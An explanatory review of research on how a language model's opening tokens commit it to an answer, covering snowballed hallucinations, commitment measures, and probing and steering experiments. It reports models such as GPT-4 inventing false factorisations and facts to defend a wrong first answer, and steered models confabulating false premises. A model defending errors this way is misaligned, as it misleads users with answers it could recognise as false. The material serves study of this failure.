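# How a language model's first words fix the rest of its answer

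## How a model writes an answer, and what it means to commit to one

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, a chat model from OpenAI, whether 9677 is prime. It answered "No" and gave 13 × 745 as the factorisation. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it was not.

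Large language models write from left to right, one small unit of text at a time, and they cannot delete a unit after writing it. The first few units of a response, its opening, often largely determine how the response ends. After a wrong "No", a model may defend the error with further false claims that it rejects when asked about them separately, which Zhang, Press and colleagues call snowballing. Openings also matter for safety, because a reply to a dangerous request usually continues very differently after "Sure" than after "I cannot". Researchers have explained this pattern in several ways, and comparing their explanations takes some knowledge of how a model produces text and what an experimenter can measure during the process.

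### Tokens and their probabilities

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program that splits text into tokens, called the tokenizer, also splits numbers. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it breaks long numbers into chunks of three digits from the left (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*), so GPT-4 would receive 9677 as 967 followed by 7. "Yes" and "No" are normally single tokens, so a model can answer a hard yes-or-no question in one step, before writing out any reasoning.

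At each step, the network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the model picks "all", it adds the word to the context and runs again on the longer text. In their example, the probability that the next word is "the" then rises from 0.33 to 0.77. This process, in which the model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, is called autoregressive generation.

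The probability of a whole response follows from the product rule, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out as the basis of language modelling. For a prompt q and response tokens x₁ to xₘ:

P(x₁, …, xₘ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | q, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Every later factor is conditioned on the first token x₁, so a different opening can change the probabilities the model uses to choose each later token. The rule does not determine how large the change is. It may be negligible, as when a response opens with "Well" instead of "So", or it may determine the answer.

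### Choosing a token and keeping it

The network supplies only probabilities, and a separate decoding rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same context produces the same text every time, which suits experiments. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that maximising the probability of the next token need not lead to the most probable sequence. In an invented example, "No" has probability 0.55 as the first token, and the most likely explanation after it has probability 0.3. "Yes" has probability 0.45, and its most likely explanation has probability 0.5. Greedy decoding writes "No" and ends with a text of probability 0.165, although the text that begins with "Yes" has probability 0.225. Beam search keeps several candidate texts as it goes and can find the better one. Jurafsky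 and Martin recommend it for tightly constrained tasks such as machine translation; for most other purposes people prefer text with some variety.

Answers vary because the model samples, drawing each next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27. Temperature changes how often each opening appears, but it doesn't let the model take back an opening it has already written.

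That permanence comes from how the model generates text. Each step takes the text so far as input, and the model's own words are part of that input just as the user's are. *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) describes standard decoding as forcing uncertainty into a definite choice at every token, and lists designs that delay that choice. Diffusion language models, for instance, revise a whole sequence over repeated passes. Naparstek's own system, unlike ordinary chat models, keeps a short tail of the text as adjustable numbers before turning it into tokens.

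A model can't change a token once it has written it, but it can still change its answer. Asked whether a number is prime, it can write "No", try a few divisions, and conclude that the number is prime. Researchers call this recovery, meaning a return to a correct or safe answer after a wrong or unsafe opening. How often models recover has to be measured, and much of the debate about openings concerns why they so often don't.

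### From base model to chat model

A base model has learned only to predict text, so to get an answer from one, a user typically has to write a text in which an answer comes next. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", after which they expect "Charles" to be very likely, followed by "Darwin". Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it first on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on pairs of responses to the same request, where people have marked one as better. If the better response declines to help with a crime and the worse one complies, training makes the refusal more probable. A refusal and a compliant response often differ from their first words, so this training may well change how the model begins its answers.

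Researchers locate the changes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For next-token distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token)), and it is zero when the two are identical. As an invented example, suppose a chat model gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 at the first position, where its base model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the chat model from the base model is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The order matters, and swapping the models gives about 0.51. If the two models assign identical probabilities ten tokens later, the divergence there is zero, and training changed this response only near the start.

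### Ways of intervening and looking inside

Prefilling means supplying the first tokens of a model's response so that it must continue from them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide to older Claude models, gives a harmless example. If the response already begins with an opening brace, the character that starts a record in the data format JSON, the model writes the data without any pleasantries first. An experimenter can also start a response with "No" and read what follows, even on questions where the model would almost never start that way. Some current models no longer allow prefilling. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can return an error when a request contains a prefill or sets the temperature.

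Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. For 9677 it could consist of trial divisions by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 97, the largest prime below the number's square root, with "Yes" only at the end. These are ordinary tokens, so they join the context along with any mistakes they contain. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In Claude Opus 5.5 this thinking is always on, and according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* its text is hidden by default. The first word a user sees from such a model may come long after the first token it wrote, so anyone making a claim about the model's "opening" has to specify which of the two they mean.

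Two further tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes on its way from the context to the next-token probabilities. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from them. For example, a researcher could record the activations at the end of a thousand yes/no questions, label each with the answer the model went on to give, train the classifier on them, and test it on new questions. If it predicted the new answers well, information about the answer must have been present before the first word, though the model might not have used it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress this limitation in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* when they explain why they don't define commitment with a probe. Steering helps test whether the model uses the information. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as the one that separates the "Yes" cases from the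 "No" cases, and checks whether the answer changes.

### Commitment as something to measure

Commitment is the point in a response after which the final answer rarely changes, however the model continues. To test whether a model has committed by a given token, we can cut the response after that token, sample many continuations, and count how often each final answer appears.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, turned this test into a systematic method. They start from one complete response and note, at each position, which other tokens the model might plausibly have written there. They put in each alternative, sample a batch of continuations from it, and have a language model extract the final answer from every one. This yields a distribution of final answers o(t, w) for each token w at position t. Weighting those by the probability of each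 token gives the outlook at that position as a whole:

o(t) = Σ P(w | text before t) × o(t, w), summed over the tokens w

Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if o(t) shifts abruptly there, or if replacing it with another token would lead to different answers. In one of their examples, the model is asked about the British head of state. A response that gives the current year as 2021 goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that gives it as 2024 names King Charles. In another example, a character in a story, Billy, wakes up in either a hotel or a spaceship. The story has no final answer to count, so researchers have to compare meanings instead, and the result depends on how they compare them. Safety experiments, by contrast, can count how many finished responses complied and how many refused.

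The test requires a threshold for "rarely", and a response that counts as committed at 90% agreement may not count at 99%. It also requires randomly sampled continuations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that continuing a greedy response greedily from any point reproduces the same ending, because the procedure is deterministic. Getting the same answer from every point is therefore not evidence of early commitment.

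Their own measure avoids sampling. At each position before the answer appears, they compute the probabilities the model would give "yes" and "no" if the verdict came at that point. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is δ. Answer onset is the first token at which a reader or parsing program can tell what the answer is. Commitment time is the earliest position before onset where the eventual answer is ahead by a set margin and stays ahead by at least that margin until onset. With their margin of 2, the favoured answer holds about 88% of the probability shared between the two. The number of tokens from commitment to onset is called the lead. Because the definition of commitment depends on the eventual answer, an experimenter can apply it only after the model has answered. It doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a model can commit to a mistake.

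The two measures can disagree. Halfway through a list of trial divisions, a model might favour "yes, prime" if it had to answer immediately, even though most full continuations go on to find a factor. δ measures the immediate answer, while resampling counts the answers that full continuations reach. The definition of commitment above is based on resampling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answering a yes/no question gives "Yes" probability 0.6 and "No" probability 0.4 as its first token, and sticks with its opening answer 97% of the time. It opens with "Yes" and keeps to it with probability 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.582, and opens with "No" but switches to Yes with probability 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012. The total probability of a final Yes is 0.594, almost exactly the first-token probability, so the explanation written after the first token changes the overall chance of a Yes by only 0.6 of a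 percentage point. Resampling from the prompt would yield about 59 Yes answers in 100, compared with about 97 from just after "Yes" and about 3 from just after "No", so the model commits at its first token. If instead "Yes" is correct and the model reverses a mistaken "No" 70% of the time, the first token no longer determines the answer, and the probability of a final Yes rises to 0.582 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.862.

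The figure of 0.6 can describe two different situations, though. If it comes from repeated runs of a single question, the model's activations before the first token are the same every time, so the random draw of "Yes" or "No" must cause the difference in what follows. If it comes from a hundred questions, the model may have been nearly certain of "Yes" on sixty and of "No" on the rest, in which case the opening may only reflect a choice already made.

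One explanation is that the model stays consistent with what it has already written because its training rewarded continuations that fit the preceding text. Another is that the answer is settled before the model starts writing, and the opening is the first visible sign of it. The third is that chat training concentrated the behaviour in the opening words. For refusals, this is called shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes token probabilities mainly at the first few positions. The explanations differ on whether a model that opens wrongly has the right answer available, whether the opening causes what follows or only shows it, and whether reasoning first prevents the opening from fixing the answer. They also differ on whether errors multiply in larger models and longer answers, whether safety is weak only after the opening or at every position, and whether training can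 teach a model to recover.

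## First view: the model stays consistent with what it has said

The experiment behind the 9677 example is also the main evidence for the first explanation. Zhang, Press and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they call ChatGPT. Both models are now several generations old, so their error rates don't describe current models. The argument applies more generally, and it starts with how language models are trained.

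A language model learns to write continuations that fit other people's finished text. When it answers a question, it also has to continue its own output, errors included, and training gave it little practice with that. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In the later version of their paper (ICML 2024), Zhang and colleagues add that people make and fix mistakes while drafting but readers see only the last draft, so training text probably contains few wrong answers that the writer then takes back. After "No, 9677 is not prime", the continuation that fits is a factorisation. But 9677 is prime, so any factorisation the model writes will be false.

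Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing on questions that meet two conditions. The first is that the answer comes before the explanation, as it often does when people answer yes/no questions. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of its answers, and ChatGPT's in 98.40%. In many of the remaining cases, the models still gave a definite answer within a few tokens, with openings such as "There is no record of a U.S. Senator". The second condition is that the model cannot compute the answer in the single pass through the network that produces the first token. When both conditions hold, the model has to answer before it could have worked the answer out, so some of its answers will be wrong, and it will then explain those wrong answers.

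### Three sets of 500 questions

To test this, they wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Within each set, the correct answer is always the same, and supporting a wrong answer requires a specific false claim that a researcher can check.

Each question in the first set is whether a number is prime. The numbers are 500 primes drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always yes. When asked about 10733, GPT-4 answered no and factored it as 3 × 3577, but that product is 10731.

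Each question in the second set is whether a given state ever had a US senator who attended a given college. The researchers paired the states with twelve well-known colleges, avoiding those that have educated the most members of Congress, and removed by hand the pairs for which such a senator existed. The correct answer is therefore always no. When asked about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. It correctly said that Hale went to college at Bowdoin, then added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. The "Yes" would have had no support without that addition, so this is one of the better single examples for the consistency view.

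Each puzzle in the third set lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, and the task is to decide whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. Every puzzle uses the same map with different letters for the cities. The map has two unconnected halves of seven cities each. In each half, one city has flights to two others, and each of those has flights to two more. The question is always whether someone can get from the starting city of one half to an end point of the other, so the answer is always no. In one puzzle, GPT-4 gave the route F–H–K–G–B–I. Four of its five flights were on the list, but the flight from K to G, which would have joined the two halves, was not.

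### Putting the false claim to the model again

Whenever a model answered wrongly, it also gave a justification. In the second stage of the experiment, the researchers took the false claim from that justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the original answer in the context. They asked about each proposed factor separately ("Is 10733 divisible by 3?"). For a senator, they asked whether he had represented the state and whether he had attended the college. For a route, they asked whether its flights were on the list and whether each connected to the next.

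A false claim counted as snowballed only if the model rejected it in a new session. There, GPT-4 said that no flight went from K to G and that Hale's college was Bowdoin, so its earlier claims to the contrary both counted. It had also named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who went to Dartmouth. Smith never attended Dartmouth, but in the new session GPT-4 again said he had and gave a graduation year. That claim did not count, because the model may have had the fact wrong from the start.

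GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 39.87%. The table gives the wrong answers in each set. It also includes results added in the 2024 version, for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, and for a March 2024 rerun of the two OpenAI models.

| Model and time of test | Primes: wrong of 500 | Senators: wrong of 500 | Flights: wrong of 500 | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
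| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), spring 2023 | 339 | 153 | 410 | 60.1% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 374 | 435 | 442 | 83.4% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 248 | 265 | 487 | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 473 | 371 | 485 | 88.6% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 494 | 263 | 381 | 75.9% |

In the second stage GPT-4 recognised 87.03% of its false claims as false, ChatGPT 67.37% and Llama-2-70B-chat 93.67%. These figures are averages over the three sets, and they hide some large differences. ChatGPT rejected 96.6% of its invented routes but only 36.9% of its false factorisations, so on most of the primes it got wrong, its mistake was not a snowballed one by this definition. (For ChatGPT's senators the paper prints 98 of 153 as 68.6%, although the division gives 64.1%, so one of the numbers must be a misprint. The average changes by less than two points.)

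If GPT-4 simply had wrong information about 10733, it should have made the same mistake in both sessions. The obvious difference between the sessions is the text that came before each answer, and this is the main argument for the consistency view. Even if a model later rejects a claim, that may not prove it had the right information when it wrote the claim. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring how much probability a model assigned to the right answer before it wrote a wrong one.

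### Temperature, beam search and reasoning first

Those runs used greedy decoding. Choosing tokens less rigidly, by sampling at temperature 0.9, made little difference. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.40% to 81.67% and ChatGPT's from 60.13% to 58.53%, and recognition rates also changed by no more than about two points.

On the flight puzzles, GPT-4 erred on 88.4% of questions under greedy decoding and 87.4% at temperature 0.9, so unlucky sampling does not explain the errors. If GPT-4 had given "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities, sampling would have pulled the error rate towards 50%. For the two rates to be this close, it must have given the wrong answer an average probability of roughly 92% or more on the puzzles it got wrong under greedy decoding.

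Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, which could in principle drop a candidate text that began badly. OpenAI's interface did not allow it, so they ran it on Llama-2-70B-chat with ten candidates. Errors fell from 248 to 176 on the primes and from 487 to 459 on the flights, but rose from 265 to 365 on the senators. The total stayed at 1,000 wrong answers out of 1,500.

Asking for reasoning first had a much larger effect. With "Let's think step by step" added to each question, GPT-4's error rate fell to 3.87% and ChatGPT's to 9.40%, and neither model got any senator questions wrong. The 2023 paper reports that GPT-4's snowballing rate under this prompt was still about 95%, but that is a share of the remaining errors. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, 21 on flights and 37 on primes. When asked separately, it rejected the false claim in 20 of the flight cases and 35 of the prime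 cases. These 55 snowballed answers made up 3.7% of all questions, compared with 1,086, or 72.4%, under the direct prompt. The paper also calls ChatGPT's rate similarly high, although it gives the average as 44.25%. That average weights ChatGPT's two mistakes on primes, neither of which snowballed, the same as its 139 mistakes on flights.

The mistakes that remained show that snowballing can happen without a "Yes" or "No" at the start. In one flight puzzle, ChatGPT wrote partway through its reasoning that three flights left city E, when only two did. It then listed three, including a flight to C that it rejected in a separate session. It seems to have added the false flight to match the number it had already given.

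Reasoning first was also a less reliable remedy than the early results suggested. It didn't reduce Llama-2-70B-chat's overall error rate, which went from 66.67% to 66.87%. And when the researchers combined three problems into one question, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime, GPT-4 failed on 56.87% of the questions and ChatGPT on 60.20%, even with the step-by-step prompt. Having three chances to make a mistake doesn't account for this. GPT-4 had erred on 7.4% of the single-number prime questions, so three independent attempts would produce at least one error about 21% of the time, but it erred on 70.4% of the combined prime questions. Zhang and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had gone back to answering early. The new wording may also have contributed to the errors on the senator questions, because asking which of several states have had a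 senator from Princeton suggests that at least one has, and none had.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers put more weight in training on reasoning that precedes the answer. Developers could also fine-tune models on examples in which the model gives a wrong solution, admits the mistake with a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then gives the right one, or they could give models special tokens for backtracking. GPT-4 already corrected itself in a few cases, and the researchers wanted training to make that more common. They did not test these ideas because they could not fine-tune either OpenAI model.

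### What one step can compute

The second condition rests on a theorem. The models discussed here are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. This makes them fast to train but limits how many operations can run one after another within a single step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by comparing transformers with circuits built from threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least k (or at most k) of its input bits are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when, as the input grows, their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial.

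Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that reads n tokens and stores its internal numbers with a precision on the order of log n bits can compute only what lies in TC⁰ in one step. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this result to precision far beyond anything practical.

Another class, L, links this bound to the flight puzzles. It contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is complete for L, so every other problem in L can be translated into it. If connectivity were in TC⁰, all of L would be too. Complexity theorists generally doubt this, though nobody has ruled it out. If they are right, no transformer can solve connectivity for networks of every size in a single step. The bound doesn't cover a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it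 back, so the theory fits the improvement under the step-by-step prompt.

The argument fits the three sets of questions less well. The theorem is about what happens as inputs grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve such problems easily when inputs are small. Zhang and colleagues, whose puzzles have fourteen cities, concede this in a footnote. The map's design weakens the argument further, because no route from a starting city to an end point takes more than two flights. Such a route from s to t exists exactly when some city c has a flight from s and a flight to t. A circuit can test every candidate for c at the same time and then check whether any passed, so its depth does not grow with the number of cities. Even a much larger version of this puzzle would therefore lie inside TC⁰. A transformer may not have learned this solution in training, but the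 theorem does not show that it couldn't carry it out.

For primes, even the conditional argument has a gap. A method published in 2004 tests primality in polynomial time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem cannot be in TC⁰ unless it is also in L. That is true of every problem, since TC⁰ is part of L. They cite no result showing that primality lies outside L, or that it is as hard as anything in L, as connectivity is known to be. The numbers are also small enough that GPT-4 receives 9677 as two tokens, and only 2,094 primes lie between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large network to memorise.

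The senator questions are not sequential in this sense, because someone with the records could check the colleges of all a state's senators at once. GPT-4 still got 87.0% of them wrong, almost the same rate as on the flight questions, so a long chain of dependent steps did not cause its errors there. A looser version of the second condition still fits these results. Recalling each senator's college may be hard before the model writes its first word and easy once it has written the names, which would explain why both models made no mistakes when they reasoned first. That is a plausible account of how these models retrieve facts, but it does not depend on TC⁰.

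### A default rather than a guess

If the models could not find the answer in one step, we would expect them to guess, and a guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time. But GPT-4 was right 16.6% of the time, and in March 2024 it denied that 494 of the 500 primes were prime. Scores that far below 50% point to a systematic default, "No" for primes and "Yes" for senators and flights. Because every question in a set has the same correct answer, a model that always gives its default answer scores either 0 or 100% on that set, regardless of what it can compute.

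In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) added 500 composite numbers from the same range to the same 500 primes and tested the March and June 2023 versions of both OpenAI models. Asked for a direct answer, the models scored between 50.5% and 60.4%, not much better than guessing. When asked to reason step by step, the June version of GPT-4 mostly answered without doing so, and its replies averaged four characters. It labelled 499 of the composites and 488 of the primes as composite, so its accuracy would look close to zero on the primes alone and close to perfect on the composites alone.

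The default also makes it harder to tell how much reasoning first helps. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test on 500 harder composites, each a product of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime. Its step-by-step replies often listed the divisors to check, then declared without dividing that none of them worked. A model that does this will score very well on a set of only primes, so when step-by-step prompting cut GPT-4's errors on the primes from 374 to 37, part of the gain may have come from a change in its default answer. Some of the gain was probably real, since the March version's accuracy also rose from 59.6% to 84.0% on the balanced set from Chen and colleagues. But they drew their composites at random, and about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to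 recognize.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) gave all three sets to fourteen models from 2023 and 2024, with questions that asked for the yes or no first. It scored GPT-4 as wrong 86% of the time and Llama-3-70B 87%. Several weaker models were wrong closer to half the time, including Alpaca-7B at 55% and Llama-2-7B at 57%, although others of that size did as badly as GPT-4. The correct answer is "Yes" for the primes and "No" for the other two sets, so a model that always gave the same answer would be wrong on at most two of the three. To be wrong 86% of the time, a model has to lean towards "No" on primes and "Yes" on the rest, which also suggests that it picked up a separate tendency for each kind of question.

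None of this refutes the consistency view. A default explains why GPT-4 opens with "No", and consistency explains why it then writes 3 × 3577. But the test used only prime numbers, so we don't know how often GPT-4 gives false factors after a correct "No" about a composite number. If it does so just as often as after a wrong "No", the false factors have more to do with poor arithmetic than with defending an error.

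The second stage is also one-sided, because the right answer about an invented factor is always "No". A model inclined to say "No" to questions about division would therefore seem to recognise its mistakes. Between spring 2023 and March 2024, the number of primes that GPT-3.5 said were not prime rose from 339 to 473, and the share of its false factors that it rejected rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. A stronger inclination to answer "No" to questions about numbers would produce both changes. The paper has no control with true factors, which would show whether this explains the results.

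There is also some evidence that models don't always stay consistent with what they have said. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 in March 2023 tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards. In their example, it began with "No" and then reasoned to the correct conclusion that 17077 is prime. They scored the reply as wrong because of its first word. Zhang and colleagues likewise judged replies by whether they began with "Yes" or "No", so their error rates don't measure how often a model later reversed its first answer.

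The false factors may also come from the question itself. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open model that denied 10463 is prime and factored it as 103 × 101, which is actually 10403. When the fragments "104" and "63" and the word "prime" appeared in otherwise nonsensical prompts, the model kept giving 103 as a factor. This suggests that digits in the prompt help determine which false factor a model writes. The "No" is still a good explanation for why the model writes a factorisation at all, together with the prompt's instruction to factor any number that isn't prime.

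### Later models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the full two-stage experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues repeat only the first stage, so they measure wrong answers without testing whether a model would reject its own justification. To study the Llama models' errors on the senator questions, they also searched C4, a large collection of web text that they treated as a likely source of training data. C4 commonly contained the correct college, so missing information cannot explain all of those errors. In *SCE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reused the prime and senator questions to test a method for combining the answers of several models, but the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

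Newer work mostly studies related behaviour on other tasks. *PHRBench* (October 2026) is a benchmark concerning how models reason after a hallucination. The finding closest to the invented flights is in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), which reports that reasoning models given puzzles about colouring a network sometimes invent connections that the puzzle doesn't contain. In one version of the task, 33 of 39 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 would have been correct if the invented connections had been real. The model invented these connections before it gave its answer, so an opening "Yes" or "No" cannot have produced them.

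## Second view: the decision is made before the first word

The consistency view explains why GPT-4 went on to factor 9677 after writing "No", but not why it wrote "No" in the first place or why it gave the same wrong answer for most of the other primes. On the second view, the model's activations already favoured an answer by the time it had read the question, and both the opening and the explanation follow from that.

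If a model answers with its first token, this view is partly true by construction. The network computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from its activations at the end of the prompt, so whatever favors one answer over the other must already be in those activations. A harder test is to have the model reason before answering and check whether its activations before the reasoning predict the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran this test in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They call reasoning post-hoc when the model settles on its answer before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it.

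### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues gave four tasks with yes/no answers to five instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. In Anachronisms, the model judges whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In Logical Deduction, it judges a statement, such as one about the order of three books on a shelf. In the other two tasks, it judges whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

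Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The model chose between options A and B, which the researchers put in random order so that a probe could not succeed by learning a preference for one letter. They recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything, and sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave. The probe is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

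w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w, so it is higher the more closely x points in the "yes" direction. Cox and colleagues measured how well the scores separate the two answers by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the AUC on 500 new questions at the best layer and, in brackets, the percentage-point change in accuracy when the model reasoned first.

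| Model | Anachronisms | Logical Deduction | Social | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

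On two of the tasks, probes can predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model starts to reason. Logical Deduction is the exception. Cox and colleagues attribute this to the model working out the answer as it writes, since reasoning improves accuracy most on that task. The figures only partly support this explanation. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions (9.4 points on average, against 9.7 on Logical Deduction), where the probes did far better. And on Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, even though its answers were the easiest to predict in advance. So reasoning can improve a model's accuracy even when its final answer is fairly predictable beforehand.

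The probes seem to track the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. After reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 67.2% of the Anachronisms questions right, yet the probe's AUC was 0.988. With equal numbers of yes and no questions, a perfect detector of the correct answer could reach about 0.80 at most, because the model often gave a different answer. Unless many of the model's errors were replies with no readable answer, the activations must also have predicted its mistakes.

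### Pushing the answer the other way

To find out whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They increased the size of α in steps of 2, up to 20, on questions the model had answered correctly. A strong enough push in any direction might break the model and leave it guessing, which would change half its yes/no answers. To check for this, they also pushed in random directions, equal in length to w and at right angles to it. The share of answers these pushes flipped generally levelled off at around half. Pushing along the probe direction flipped more answers in every comparison, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random pushes affected less. The comparison is imperfect because the random pushes were also tested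 on questions the model had originally got wrong.

One of the sports questions concerns an implausible sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and correctly called the sentence implausible. With α = 8, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the model invents a premise from which the steered answer follows. This closely resembles GPT-4's claim that John P. Hale had attended Pennsylvania's law school, but in the Messi case the false premise came before the answer, and the researchers were steering the model towards that answer as it wrote.

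The other failure they had predicted is non-entailment, where the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B was given the premise that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and had to judge the statement that limes were the cheapest. When steered towards "no", it repeated the premise and then labelled the statement implausible.

Many steered answers fit neither description. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning in a random sample of 200, and it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as hallucination, their term for reasoning with a false premise and a conclusion that doesn't follow. Hallucinations became more common as the steering got stronger, so part of the effect is a general breakdown in reasoning. The confabulations are better evidence for this view, because a model has to reason fairly well to choose a falsehood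 that would support its answer.

How much this supports the second view depends on when the steering acted. Cox and colleagues added w at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer. They cite the non-entailment cases as evidence that the steering did not work by changing the reasoning, since the reasoning stayed correct while the answer flipped. But a direct push on the words "yes" and "no" at the end would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge this, and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer as a way to separate the two. For now, they claim only that a direction available before the reasoning can influence the answer, and leave open whether steering edits an earlier decision. (On the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS-20B, the same steering had almost no effect beyond that of a random push.)

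### Deciding whether to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for early decisions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The decision was whether to call a tool, that is, to write a request to run a function such as a weather lookup. They took their questions from two benchmarks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and When2Call, where the model may also answer directly, ask for missing information or say it can't help.

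They trained a separate probe for each position in the response and each layer they sampled. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC fell sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning but was close to perfect again by the end. The decision the probes predicted before the reasoning matched the one they predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

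The dip could mean that the models reconsider, or it could come from the measurement. At the end of the prompt, every example is at the same point in its text, but 5% of the way into the reasoning, each is in the middle of a different sentence. This may make the decision harder to read even if it hasn't changed. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found a similar curve for a Qwen model given a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Although the hint was in the prompt throughout, a probe's accuracy at recovering the hinted option fell from 99% at the start of the reasoning to nearly the chance level of 25% in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end.

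Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models with the difference between the average activations in the "tool" and "no tool" cases, measured just before the reasoning. They tried to remove the call in 100 examples where the model had made one, and to add a call in 100 where it hadn't. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped under the strongest steering. GLM-Z1-9B had no setting without reasoning.

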